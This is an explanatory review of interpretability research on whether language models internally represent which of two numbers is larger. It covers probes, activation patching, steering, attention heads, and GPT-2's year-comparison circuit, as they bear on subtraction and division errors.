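# Whether language models encode which of two numbers is larger, and what this explains about subtraction and division errors

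## What it means for a model to encode which number is larger

A language model is a neural network that writes text one small piece at a time. When it reads "325 − 329 =" and answers directly, the first character of the correct answer, −4, is a minus sign. Someone working on paper can find the difference and add the sign afterwards, but a model writes from left to right, so the fact that 325 is smaller than 329 has to be available inside the network, in some usable form, before it writes any digit. Researchers disagree about what form that fact takes, and it is easy to mistake something else for it.

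In *Can LLMs subtract numbers?*, Jobanputra, Walter and colleagues (2025) tested eight base models, which are models that have been pretrained but not instruction-tuned. Qwen3-8B, Gemma-2-27B and Llama-3.1-70B solved nearly every subtraction with a positive answer but under 5% of those with a negative answer. Yet in the three models whose final layers the team examined, a simple classifier could identify the correct sign from those layers 99 to 100% of the time.

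The two numbers an operation acts on are its operands, here a = 325 and b = 329. Their order determines the sign of a − b, which is negative exactly when a is smaller than b. Swapping them doesn't change the magnitude, the size without the sign, which is 4 either way. Whole-number division also depends on which operand is larger. Dividing 325 by 329 gives a quotient of 0 and a remainder of 325, while dividing 329 by 325 gives a quotient of 1 and a remainder of 4. For positive operands, the quotient of a divided by b is zero exactly when a is smaller than b. The written procedures also involve smaller comparisons at individual steps, which determine when a subtraction needs a borrow and how large each digit of a long-division quotient can be.

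Some vocabulary is needed to say where in a model such a fact might sit. A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens. Llama 3 has a single token for every integer from 0 to 999, whereas Mistral 7B has one token per digit, so 325 is one unit for the former and three for the latter. The model turns each token into a vector (a list of 4,096 numbers in Llama 3 8B) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The vector at one token position after one layer is a hidden state. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, write the update at each layer as a sum:

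hidden state after layer l = hidden state after layer l − 1 + attention output + MLP output

Attention heads bring in information from earlier token positions, and the MLP transforms the vector at a single position. Each layer adds its output to the existing vector, and researchers call this running sum the residual stream. In "325 − 329 =", information about each operand starts at that operand's position. Attention has to carry information about both operands to the equals sign, where the model computes a score, or logit, for each candidate next token.

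### How models encode single numbers

How a model represents a single number is the best-studied part of the problem. Researchers usually study it with a linear probe, a linear regression or classifier trained to predict some quantity from the model's hidden states. Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024), in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, gave LLaMA-2 models and Mistral-7B addition problems with operands of two to ten digits, and trained probes to predict the base-2 logarithm of each operand. The predictions correlated strongly with the true values at every layer, including the earliest, but at every layer fewer than half of them were within 1% of the right number. Probes with an extra nonlinear layer did not clearly perform better.

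"Linearly" in that title means that a linear probe can read the logarithm of a number, not that the model spaces numbers evenly. *Number Representations in LLMs* (AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues, 2025) measured the spacing. It found the direction along which hidden states varied most, then calculated the factor by which the gaps between successive powers of ten grew along it. This factor would be 10 on an ordinary number line and 1 on a logarithmic one. Across six models, it was between 0.54 and 1.33. When the true values guided the choice of direction, as they do in a linear probe, it ranged from 1.15 to 14.87. A probe is fitted to the direction that best predicts its target, so it can miss compression that dominates the geometry as a whole.

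*Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026) measured distances between hidden states for 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000. In the Llama and Mistral models it mainly studied, these distances matched logarithmic differences between the numbers better than linear differences at all 16 layers in the main analysis. Cacioli reconciles this with the success of linear probes by noting that a logarithmic curve is nearly straight over a short range, so a linear probe can succeed on a code that is compressed overall.

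Other codes represent each decimal digit separately. Levy and Geva (2024) proposed in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* that models give each digit its own circle, with a digit t at the point (cos 2πt/10, sin 2πt/10). They proposed this partly because model errors, including errors in comparison, often looked like a single misread digit. Their circular probes recovered every digit of a number correctly about 91% of the time in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B. The same method rarely exceeded 20% in most other bases, and reading the whole value from one large circle worked less than 1% of the time.

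Circles are one kind of sinusoidal code, in which the coordinates of a number's vector rise and fall in regular waves as the number grows. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024) found a small set of these waves in the later layers of GPT-J and Phi-2 during addition. In *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) built a probe based on such waves. It recovered exact integers from the input vectors of most models they tried with near-perfect accuracy, better than linear and logarithmic probes. The exception was OLMo 2 32B, which lacks a clear wave pattern but still does arithmetic well. In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) extended the method to hidden states in ordinary sentences and got above 80% accuracy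 in nearly every setting.

Finding waves in a model's number vectors is weaker evidence of what the model encodes than recovering numbers from those vectors. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every model they examined, and also in a plain count of how often each number occurs in the training text. They then trained a transformer and an LSTM, an older kind of network, on the same data. The LSTM had the stronger peak at period 10, but a linear probe could not recover the last digit from its vectors at better than chance, while the same kind of probe did well on the transformer.

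A hidden state can contain several of these codes at once, because it has thousands of dimensions and a size code and several circles together need only a handful. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted number vectors in three models with one straight-line component plus circles of period 2, 5, 10 and 100, a combination they call a generalised helix. Levy and Geva also leave open the possibility that other, redundant codes exist alongside their digit circles.

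### Value encoding and relational encoding

All of the codes above are value encodings, which are internal information about how large one number is. A relational encoding is internal information about how two numbers compare, such as whether a is larger than b. A model can have value encodings without a relational encoding. Similarly, a reader can work out which of two mountains is higher from a table of their heights, even if no column records the comparison.

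A linear probe has trouble telling the two situations apart, for a reason that takes only a few lines of algebra. Suppose that the hidden state h at the equals sign contains the logarithms of both operands along two different directions, u and v, with everything else in a remainder r:

h = (log a) u + (log b) v + r

If the remainder does not interfere, there is a probe vector p whose product with h returns log a, and another, q, that returns log b. Subtracting them gives

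(p − q) · h = log a − log b = log(a/b)

which is positive when a is larger, negative when b is larger and zero when they are equal. But p − q is itself just a vector, so it is a perfectly good linear probe. A researcher who trains a classifier on "is a larger than b?" will find it, or something close to it, and will report high accuracy even if no part of the model ever compares the operands. The probe does the subtraction.

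The supposition is realistic. Zhu and colleagues found in LLaMA-2-7B that a probe could recover an operand's value at any token position after the operand, though less accurately at the last one. So both values are likely to be present in the same hidden state by the end of the prompt.

Comparing two separately decoded values is more reliable when the numbers are further apart. In base-2 logarithms, 325 is about 8.344 and 329 about 8.362, a difference of 0.018. If the two decoded logarithms have independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation σ, the chance of ordering the numbers correctly is Φ(|log a − log b| / (σ√2)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For 325 and 329, this chance is roughly 81% if the errors are typically 1% of the number, and about 57% if they are 5%. Even with 5% errors, 325 and 900 are easy to order. Close pairs are therefore more informative,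 because a probe could separate 300 from 900 using very crude values.

The algebra also needs a code that rises with the number, which a circular code doesn't do because it places 9 right next to 0. A weighted sum of a circle's two coordinates is a single wave, which rises for at most half its period, but ordering the digits takes a score that rises from 0 to 9. So no linear probe can correctly order every pair of digits from their two circles alone. Waves of period 2, 5 and 10 even give 13 and 93 identical codes. A richer set of waves, including long ones, can add up to something close to a rising line, which makes the order linearly readable again. A linear probe's success therefore suggests that the hidden state contains something that tracks size, but leaves open whether it is a comparison or two separate sizes.

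### Three levels of evidence

Claims that a model encodes which number is larger can rest on evidence of quite different strength:

1. Decodability: a probe can read the relation from hidden states.
2. Decodability beyond the values: a probe can read the relation more accurately than the stored values allow.
3. Causal control: changing the relation inside the model changes the answer in the predicted direction.

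Jobanputra and colleagues showed plain decodability for the sign of a − b. Belinkov's *Probing Classifiers* (2021) reviewed the promise and shortcomings of this kind of result. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, still makes the same distinction: an accurate probe shows that information can be decoded, but not whether the model depends on it. In one sense the standard is trivial to meet, because the characters "325 − 329" already determine which number is larger, so any hidden state that preserves them does too. A probe measures how easily a method of limited power, such as a linear classifier, can extract the answer.

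To go beyond the values, one needs a baseline. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, developed a method for this on linguistic properties such as parts of speech. They train one probe on the baseline alone and another on the baseline together with the hidden state, and credit the hidden state only with the difference:

performance(baseline + hidden state) − performance(baseline)

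For number comparison, the natural baseline is the pair of read-out values. If adding the hidden state improves the comparison, the hidden state contains useful information that is missing from those two values.

Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, tested seven open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on questions such as whether 5.7 × 10² or 580 is larger. They trained separate probes to predict the size of each number, the logarithm of their ratio, and which was larger. When the two numbers were within about 15% of each other, comparing their predicted sizes did no better than chance. The probe trained to predict which was larger generally did better, and much better in four of the models.

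That is evidence for something more than two rough sizes, but how much more depends on the baseline. A logarithmic probe may recover only a rough value when a sinusoidal code holds the exact one, and the classifier could be using the exact one. The errors in the two values may also be correlated. If a hidden state encodes both operands as 3% too large, each value is wrong but their ratio is right, so a probe that predicts the ratio directly will beat one that reads the values separately. Such a result therefore rules out only the particular value read-out used as the baseline, not every value encoding.

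Neither kind of probing shows that the model uses what the probe finds, a limit that Yuchi and colleagues acknowledge in their own results. To test this, researchers have to intervene in the computation. In activation patching, they save a hidden state from one prompt and insert it at the matching place while the model runs on a second prompt. If the output moves toward the first prompt's answer, the inserted state carried information that the model uses. Kantamneni and Tegmark patched in only the part of the state that their helix describes. On problems of the form a − 23, this raised the correct answer's logit by 7.05, compared with 7.45 for the whole state. However, they kept a between 23 and 99, so no answer was negative. The experiment shows that an encoding of value matters in subtraction, but it doesn't test how a model determines the sign.

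Patching has also shown that models can encode information without using it. In Mistral-7B, Zhu and colleagues found that patching the operand tokens changed the sum, while patching the ordinary words around them had almost no effect. They concluded that the model merely "memorized" most of the later copies of a number, though not the one at the last token. A linear probe can compare two numbers when one hidden state contains both, but those copies may have no effect on the model's answer.

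Steering is the more targeted intervention. Researchers add a chosen direction to the hidden state, or subtract it, and see how the output changes. Zhu and colleagues steered along the direction their probe had learned for the answer, and the model produced a larger number in 73% of cases at the best range of layers. Levy and Geva rotated the circular representation of one digit by half a turn, which should add 5 to that digit modulo 10 and so change 375 into 325. The model produced exactly the intended number only 10 to 15% of the time, and a close one in about half of all cases. Steering along a linear value direction produced the intended number less than 1% of the time.

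Steering may not work at the layers where a model's encoding of size is easiest to read. When Cacioli pushed Llama-3-8B-Instruct along the direction for size, its comparisons shifted about four times as much as under random directions at layer 5, but hardly more than under random directions at layer 23, where the logarithmic geometry was clearest. The effect of steering on signs also varies between models. In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, Agarwal, J. and Rajbhar (2026) flipped most wrongly written minus signs in Llama-3.3-70B by subtracting one direction, but the same edit did almost nothing in Phi-4. A failed edit is hard to interpret because a model may hold the same information in several places or in a form that a single direction does not capture.

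A successful edit supports a relational encoding only if it changes which operand the model records as larger without changing either stored value. In "325 − 329 =", for example, an edit that raises the stored value of a from 325 to 340 removes the minus sign, but it also changes the answer to 11. An edit that reverses only a separate record of which operand is larger should make the model write 4.

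## The view that models compute the comparison as a feature of its own

On one view, a model that reads "325 − 329 =" computes at some layer that 325 is the smaller number and adds this result to the residual stream, where later layers can use it without going back to the operands. The model would then have a relational encoding separate from any encodings of the numbers' values. The best evidence for this view comes from two 2026 studies. One found that probes can identify the larger of two numbers even in models whose own answers are often wrong, and the other traced a comparison signal to particular attention heads. Neither study used subtraction. Both prompted models explicitly to compare numbers, which makes a signal easier to find but harder to interpret.

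### Probes on mixed-notation questions

Yuchi and colleagues made comparison difficult by writing the two numbers in different notations, as in "Which is larger, 5.7 × 10² or 580?" When both numbers are in the same notation, a model can count the digits and compare them from left to right, which they found models did with 100% accuracy. In mixed notation, a model must also account for the exponent. They generated 1,400 pairs for each length from two to nine digits, 11,200 in total, and converted one number in each pair to scientific notation. They set aside 1,600 pairs for the final test.

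They trained three linear probes on each of the seven models. The value probe predicts a number's logarithm from that number's last token. The ratio probe predicts log₂(a/b) from the last token of the prompt, and the classifier uses the same token to predict only whether a is larger than b.

The classifiers were right on 93.5 to 98.9% of the test pairs. When the models answered in words, only 50 to 70% of their answers were right, and guessing would get 50%. The table gives each model's accuracy in percent, including results from a fine-tuning experiment discussed below.

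| Model | Classifier | Written answer | Written answer after ordinary fine-tuning | Written answer after fine-tuning with probe loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 95.6 | 57.8 | 86.7 | 89.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 97.4 | 64.2 | 84.1 | 95.2 |
| Llama-2-7B | 98.4 | 50.8 | 94.4 | 94.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 94.8 | 55.1 | 96.4 | 95.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 96.4 | 50.0 | 95.7 | 99.3 |
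| OLMo-2-7B | 93.5 | 53.4 | 87.8 | 90.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 98.9 | 70.0 | 96.2 | 99.0 |
| Average | 96.4 | 57.3 | 91.6 | 94.8 |

An average over all pairs says little about close ones, and close pairs are where a separate comparison would show. Take 5.7 × 10² and 580. Their gap in base-2 logarithms is

log₂(580/570) ≈ 0.025

The best value probe for Mistral-7B had a median error of 2.3%, which on the same scale is

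log₂(1.023) ≈ 0.033

So half the time, the error in reading one of the numbers is larger than the gap between them, and a value probe of this quality can't reliably separate 570 from 580. If the two errors are independent and normally distributed, comparing the two readings gives the right order about 64% of the time.

The measured accuracy was worse than this calculation suggests. Comparing the two value readings became less reliable once the numbers were within a factor of two. A probe with a median error of 2.3% should correctly order two numbers 15% apart more than 99% of the time, but the comparison was at chance for pairs closer than that. The readings behind the accuracy curves must therefore have been much noisier, at least for some pairs. The median error can be low even when a minority of errors are very large. The curves also come from a version of the data with up to four decimal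 digits added to each number, whereas the 2.3% comes from whole numbers. Whatever the reason, the value probes were a weak baseline for the classifier.

### Whether the classifier finds a separate feature

The classifier may have generally beaten that baseline because the models compute the comparison. It may also have done so because the team trained it directly on the comparison, while the value probes were trained on a different task and their errors were combined afterwards. As the algebra in the previous section showed, a linear classifier can subtract one stored logarithm from another, so it can do well even if the models have no comparison feature.

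The ratio probe helps to separate these explanations because, like the classifier, it learned the relation directly and reads the end of the prompt. In every model and at every ratio, it ordered numbers more accurately than the two value readings did. Some of the classifier's advantage therefore comes from training on the relation, or from reading a later position, where the model has had more opportunity to combine the two numbers. In three models, the classifier did about as well as the ratio probe, so a separate feature isn't needed to explain their results.

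In the other four models, the classifier stayed much more accurate than the ratio probe on close numbers, which is the best evidence for the view in these experiments. The difference between two stored logarithms is tiny for close numbers, about 0.025 for 570 and 580, and large for distant ones, about 6.7 for 570 and 58,000, so noise that would hide the first difference would hardly affect the second. A feature that records only which number is larger could take the same value in both cases, so a probe that reads it would lose less accuracy as the numbers get closer. Yuchi and colleagues conclude that these four models are "presumably" carrying out the comparison that the prompt asks for.

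The classifier could outperform the ratio probe even if the model has no separate comparison feature. The ratio probe minimises squared error over the whole range of ratios, so its training puts no extra weight on getting the order right when the ratio is near 1. The classifier uses logistic regression, which gives most weight to pairs near the boundary between "a is larger" and "b is larger". If the hidden state encodes the two values slightly nonlinearly, the two methods may find different directions, and the classifier's will be better for close pairs. A more direct test would be to plot the classifier's raw output against the ratio. Two flat levels with a jump between them would suggest a computed comparison, while a steady slope would suggest a difference of values.

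### Wrong answers from models with accurate probes

The gap between 96.4% for the classifiers and 57.3% for the written answers is weaker evidence than it appears that the models encode a comparison they fail to use, because the two figures come from different prompts. The classifiers were trained and tested on the bare question. For the written answers, the team first showed each model one solved example, which asked whether 9.9 × 10² or 100 is larger. The model's hidden state at the end of this longer prompt may be quite different.

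The example also affected the answers. Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B almost always repeated the second of the two numbers, whatever their values. When the team swapped the numbers in the example, Llama-2-7B almost always repeated the first instead. A score of about 50% from a model that copies a position doesn't measure how well it compares numbers. All the models improved with up to five examples that alternated the position of the right answer, but the seven open models were still near chance when the numbers were within about 7% of each other. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which scored over 92% overall with one example, got 75 to 85% on those pairs.

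Even if the gap is real, it is a problem for this view. If a model computes the comparison and then answers at random, the feature exists but explains nothing about the model's behaviour. Yuchi and colleagues suggest that the feature may form too late to affect the answer. The accurate probes come from higher layers, and across the seven models, the accuracy of written answers correlated with the average accuracy of probes on the first three layers, where the probes were still poor. Seven models are a small sample for a correlation, and a model that is better at arithmetic in general could easily have both more accurate early probes and better answers.

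The team therefore tried to change the internal representation. They fine-tuned each model on 8,000 pairs, once in the ordinary way and once with an extra term that rewarded hidden states from which the classifier could read the right answer:

total loss = answer loss + 0.02 × classifier loss

Yuchi and colleagues attached the classifier nine-tenths of the way through the layers. Written accuracy averaged 57.3% before fine-tuning, 91.6% after ordinary fine-tuning and 94.8% with the extra term. Their abstract describes the 3.22-point gain from the extra term as an improvement over base models, but it is the gain over ordinary fine-tuning. The gain over the original models is 37.5 points.

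About half of the 3.22 points comes from one model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which improved from 84.1% to 95.2%. Llama-2-7B barely changed, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct got slightly worse, by ten questions out of 1,600. The extra term also gives the model a second training signal for the task the answer loss already trains, identifying the larger number. The results show that training a comparison into a late layer can improve answers, but they don't establish that the original models had such a feature or used it. The team did not intervene on hidden states while a model was answering.

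### A comparison signal in attention heads

To find out what a model uses, researchers have to intervene on a task it can do. In *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) asked six models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters questions of the form "Is 1923 > 1987?" On 1,000 questions with random four-digit numbers, each model gave the correct answer, "Yes" or "No", a higher logit than the wrong one at least 98% of the time. For the interventions, the team paired each question whose answer was "Yes" with a version that swapped the two numbers, which made the answer "No".

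Their most detailed results are for Qwen2.5-3B, which has 36 layers with 16 attention heads each. One head at a time, they replaced the head's output at the last position of the "No" question with its output from the "Yes" question. They then measured how far the logits moved toward those of the "Yes" question, where 0 means no change and 1 means the whole distance. The two highest-scoring heads were both in layer 24. Head 5 scored 0.37 and head 7 scored 0.20, while the next best head scored 0.07. The same two heads also scored highest for two-digit and eight-digit numbers.

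The team then looked for where the signal first appears. They plotted the vectors along their top two principal components, the directions in which the vectors vary most. The outputs of heads 5 and 7 fell into two groups, one for each answer. The residual stream showed no such groups entering layer 24 but did entering layer 25. Bhardia and colleagues concluded that the two heads create the signal rather than pass it on.

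Steering supported a causal role for the heads' outputs. The team added the main direction of each head's output back to that output, varying its strength and sign, and measured the difference between the log probabilities of "Yes" and "No". This difference changed roughly in proportion to the strength, and steering with one sign often reversed the answer. Later in the network, head 5 contributed most to a neuron in layer 30 that makes "Yes" more likely, and head 7 to a neuron in layer 31 that makes "No" more likely.

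The claim that the signal is absent from the heads' input is the weak point of this argument. Two principal components show only the largest variation among thousands of dimensions, and a signal can be usable without being among the largest. Other results in the same study suggest that relevant information exists earlier. When the team patched individual connections between heads, the strongest ran from head 12 in layer 20 to both layer 24 heads.

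Attention heads also read from earlier token positions, so a model could finish the comparison at one position before a head copies the result to the last. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) makes this plausible. It found that a larger Qwen model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, when asked for the maximum of two numbers, has computed which is larger by layer 15, at the second number's position. In Qwen2.5-7B, the most influential head that Bhardia and colleagues found at the last position is in layer 18. The prompts differ, but the order is consistent with a model that compares first and moves the result afterwards. The heads in the Qwen models would then be moving a relational encoding that other components computed.

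The results differed in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, where the two groups were already visible in the residual stream before the most influential head had acted. They were visible by layer 13 of 32 in Llama and partly visible by layer 18 of 42 in Gemma, a little over 40% of the way through each model, whereas in the four Qwen models they appeared at 64 to 69%. The influential heads in Llama and Gemma therefore seem to amplify an existing signal. Bhardia and colleagues think the computation in these two models is spread over many heads. Their scores support this for Gemma, where the top head reached only 0.08 and several others came close, but not for Llama, where the top head scored 0.23 and the next 0.09, a clearer lead than in Qwen2.5-7B.

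The cause of the difference is unknown. Tokenisation might explain it, because the first token of a four-digit number holds three digits in Llama 3 and one in Qwen, which could let Llama compare sooner. But Gemma splits numbers into single digits as Qwen does, and its signal appears early, as Llama's does. The study suggests model family or training as the cause but tests neither.

### Whether the signal means "larger" or "yes"

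In the experiments of Bhardia and colleagues, the answer was always "Yes" when the first number was larger and "No" when it was smaller. The signal in heads 5 and 7 may therefore represent that the first number is larger, that the statement is true, or that the next word should be "Yes". Steering can't distinguish these possibilities, because the team measured its effect on "Yes" and "No". The neurons that the heads feed promote the same two words, as one would expect near the output under any of the three interpretations.

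Reversing the question would separate them:

| Question | Is the first number larger? | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is 1987 > 1923? | yes | Yes |
| Is 1923 > 1987? | no | No |
| Is 1987 < 1923? | yes | No |
| Is 1923 < 1987? | no | Yes |

A signal for "larger" should follow the middle column in all four rows, and a signal for "yes" should follow the last. Bhardia and colleagues report only questions like those in the first two rows, where the columns agree. Yuchi and colleagues also never asked which number is smaller. Their models had to answer with a number, so the signal could not be for "yes", but the first number was the right answer exactly when it was larger.

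The closest thing to a reversed question is in *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023), an older study of how models represent truth. Marks and Tegmark gave LLaMA-2 models 1,980 statements such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" and another 1,980 with "smaller", then plotted the hidden states by their principal components. In the 13-billion-parameter model, statements whose first number was larger fell on one side, whether they were true "larger" statements or false "smaller" ones, and the rest fell on the other. The most visible direction therefore followed which number was larger. In the 70-billion-parameter model, it followed truth, with true statements of both kinds on the same side.

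This makes the objection serious, at least for large models. Marks and Tegmark also tested a direction learned only from "larger than" statements on the 70-billion-parameter model while it judged translations of Spanish words. On average, adding the direction to the model's hidden states moved its verdict on false translations 67% of the way to its verdict on true ones, and subtracting it moved the verdict on true translations all the way to the verdict on false ones. The direction was therefore acting as a general signal for truth. *Truth is Universal* (2024) reports transfer the other way, with a truth classifier trained on other topics judging "larger than" and "smaller than" statements with 98% and 99% accuracy. The model may still have a separate signal for the relation, since it has to compare the numbers somehow before it can judge the statement. But a probe or steering direction trained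 on one wording may have captured the verdict instead of the comparison.

An earlier experiment separated the individual comparisons from the final answer. In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) told Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model, to say yes only if a price lay between two bounds. A price above the lower bound still gets "No" if it is also above the upper bound, so the first comparison alone doesn't determine the answer. The team searched for parts of the hidden state that, when swapped between two prompts, changed the model's answer as if only one of the comparisons had changed. With one such part for each bound, the answer matched the prediction in up to 86% of swaps, about as often as Alpaca solved the task (85%). Two other hypotheses, in which the model uses the midpoint of the range or treats the range as a single unit, reached 70% and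 72%.

The parts they found also worked, with 83% accuracy, when the instruction was to answer "True" or "False" instead of "yes" or "no". This rules out a signal tied to one particular word, but not one that means "this condition holds", because exceeding the lower bound always counted in favour of a positive answer.

Hindupur and colleagues came closest to the edit that the previous section called for, which reverses the model's record of which number is larger without changing the numbers. They ran Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a prompt asking for the maximum of 99 and 61, and then on the same prompt with 12 in place of 99, where the answer is 61. At the position of the second number in layer 15, they found a single direction along which the hidden state takes roughly one of two values, depending on which number is larger. When they copied only the component along that direction from the first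 run into the second, the model answered 12. If the edit had carried over the value of the first number, the answer would have been 99, so it carried over the information that the first number was larger.

This worked in all 400 test cases where the two runs differed in the first number. The same direction worked in about 65% of cases where they differed in the second number. Several neurons in the layer 15 MLP write along this direction. Across the full range of two-digit numbers, they respond positively when the second number is larger and negatively when it is smaller. This is good causal evidence for a relational encoding, and it does not involve "Yes".

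However, the team only asked for the maximum, so the direction could encode "answer with the first number" rather than "the first number is larger". A prompt asking for the minimum would distinguish the two. The numbers in each intervention test were also more than 10 apart and began with different digits, so the tests did not cover pairs like 57 and 58. The neurons computed the comparison from two separate value encodings, which earlier layers had placed in the same hidden state.

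## The view that models compare numbers by reading off each one's value

If a model places numbers in order along one direction of its hidden states, it may not need to store which of two numbers is larger. A later layer can subtract one position from the other when the prompt requires a comparison. On this view, the model encodes the relation only then, and a probe that finds it earlier is doing the subtraction itself, as in the algebra of the first section.

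A model that places numbers on a line needs only a thousand positions to order a thousand numbers, while learning each comparison separately would mean learning 499,500 pairs. The sign of the difference between two positions shows which number is larger and which is smaller, and its size gives a rough idea of how far apart they are. Positions on a line also keep comparisons consistent. A model that had learned each pair separately could treat 3 as smaller than 5, 5 as smaller than 8 and 8 as smaller than 3, but no placement on a line allows this.

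Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct works much like this when a prompt asks for the maximum of two numbers. The hidden states that Hindupur and colleagues collected from it lie along a curve, yet a single direction through the curve was enough to control the answer. One attention head in layer 14 copies the first number, a, to the position of the second, b. There it lands on a direction v₁ that is nearly perpendicular to the second number's direction v₂, so the relevant part of the hidden state is a sum:

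x = f₁(a) v₁ + f₂(b) v₂

This has the same form as the equation in the first section, with two values but no comparison yet. Replacing only these two components changed the model's answers about as often as replacing the whole hidden state. Six neurons in the layer 14 MLP then respond to limited ranges of the two numbers, and six in layer 15 combine these partial results into a comparison that holds over the whole range. When the team held these 12 neurons fixed, replacing the two values had much less effect. With three numbers in the prompt, the model computes at the second and third whether that number is the largest so far.

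These interventions show that the two values are sufficient to control the answer, but not that the model depends on them. As Hindupur and colleagues acknowledge, it may have other ways to reach the same result. The two views also describe successive stages in this model, since the comparison becomes a relational encoding in layer 15. They conflict over prompts such as "325 − 329 =", where the model isn't asked which number is larger.

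### A circuit for years in GPT-2

An older study shows how much of a comparison a model can do with only one number in the prompt. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, examined GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. They gave it sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". GPT-2 splits most years of this period into two tokens, so the next token should be a two-digit number above 32. The team made 10,000 such sentences from 120 nouns, with start years between 1102 and 1798, and scored the model by

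probability difference = P(years above 32) − P(years up to and including 32)

with each sentence's own start year in place of 32. GPT-2 averaged 81.7%, and its most probable continuation was always a valid year. Its probabilities also fell off 15 to 20 years after the start, perhaps because wars and dynasties in its training text rarely lasted longer.

The team used path patching, a form of activation patching that alters only one route through the network, to find the components responsible. They gave a chosen component activations from a copy of the sentence in which 1701 replaced 1732. A component that normally raises the probability of every year above 32 then raises the probability of every year above 01, including the wrong years from 02 to 32.

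Seven attention heads in layers 5 to 9 matter for this task. They attend from the last position in the sentence to the token 32 and copy it there. When their output is translated into scores for the model's vocabulary, it raises the score of 32 itself, so at this point the model has only the start year. The MLPs of layers 8 to 11 then make the comparison. MLP 8 mostly prepares input for the later ones. Altering its direct route to the output cut performance by 14%, while altering its routes through other MLPs cut it by 39%. MLPs 9 and 10 raise the scores of years above 32, and MLP 11 raises the scores of roughly the first 50 of those years.

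As a check, the team gave the 1701 version to every part of the model except the routes in this circuit. The probability difference was still 72.7%, which they report as 89.5% of the original. When only the circuit received the 1701 version, the difference fell to −36.6%. This is strong causal evidence that the circuit's components produce the difference. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) also traced a path back from MLP 10 through head 1 of layer 9, using *transcoders*, which are simplified stand-ins for MLPs whose units are easier to interpret.

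Each neuron in MLP 10 raises the model's scores for some years and lowers them for others in a fixed pattern, and the start year affects only how strongly it does so. No single neuron computes "greater than", but the ten most important neurons together produce a rough cut-off at the start year, and adding more makes it sharper.

The circuit relates one number in the prompt to each candidate for the next token, but never compares two numbers in the prompt with each other. In "325 − 329 =", the model has to determine the sign from two numbers already in the prompt. The circuit produces a score for every two-digit number, so to get the sign from it, another component would have to use the second operand to select one of those scores.

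### Whether the circuit reads a position on a line

When Hanna and colleagues plotted the input to GPT-2's MLPs along its two main directions of variation, the points appeared to form a line in order of start year. The model's input vectors for the years were already in the same order, apart from 02 to 09, which formed a separate cluster.

But the team could not show that GPT-2 uses this order. Removing the directions they had plotted hardly changed its performance. They then removed all the information about the start year that a linear method could read from the heads' outputs, and the probability difference fell only from 81.7% to 64.7%. Some information about the start year must therefore reach the MLPs in another form. It could be a nonlinear code, or the identity of the token 32, which the MLPs might use to look up a learned list of later years. Hanna and colleagues place the mechanism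 somewhere between memorisation and general mathematical ability.

Its behaviour on other prompts points the same way. The table uses 32 as the example throughout.

| Prompt | Valid continuation | GPT-2's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| The war started in the year 1732 and ended in the year 17 | above 32 | above 32 |
| The price of that watch ranges from $ 1732 to $ 17 | above 32 | above 32 |
| 1732 is smaller than 17 | above 32 | 32 |
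| The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17 | below 32 | above 32 |
| The war lasted from the year 732 BC to the year 7 | below 32 | above 32 |

The year circuit alone recovered 98.8% of performance on the prompts about the start of a war and 88.9% on those about a range of prices, so it isn't limited to one sentence or to dates. The correct answer to the "smaller than" prompt is also a larger number, which the circuit could have supplied, but GPT-2 used other heads and MLPs and repeated the number in the prompt. With BC dates and reversed spans, GPT-2 used the year circuit when it should not have.

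If a model represented numbers along a line by value, "less than" should be as easy as "greater than", because a later layer would only have to reverse a sign. GPT-2 does not handle the two equally well. The BC case is the closest to subtraction, since a BC year resembles a negative number, with a larger magnitude meaning an earlier date. But GPT-2 is a small, old model, so its failures are weak evidence of what current models can do.

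### What a model with half the layers keeps

Distillation trains a small model to imitate the output probabilities of a larger one. DistilGPT-2, distilled from GPT-2, has six layers instead of 12, so it lacks layers 9 to 11, where most of GPT-2's year comparison takes place. In *What Survives Distillation?*, Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026) tested both models on 1,000 year-span prompts. DistilGPT-2 was right on 87.3% and GPT-2 on 94.0%. The average total probability given to valid years was 0.750 for DistilGPT-2 and 0.855 for GPT-2. The gap was much larger on a task that requires tracking which of two named people receives an object, where DistilGPT-2 was right on 35.2% of prompts and GPT-2 on 94.8%.

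The largest contributions to the answer come from layer 9 in GPT-2 but from layer 4 in DistilGPT-2. Head 1 in each of these layers has a similar attention pattern, with an average correlation of 0.945. Faumi and Sumanathilaka describe this as the student model, DistilGPT-2, remapping its teacher's "comparison head". But according to Hanna and colleagues, the head in GPT-2 copies the start year, and the MLPs make the comparison. The finding is therefore that a copying head has a close counterpart in the smaller model.

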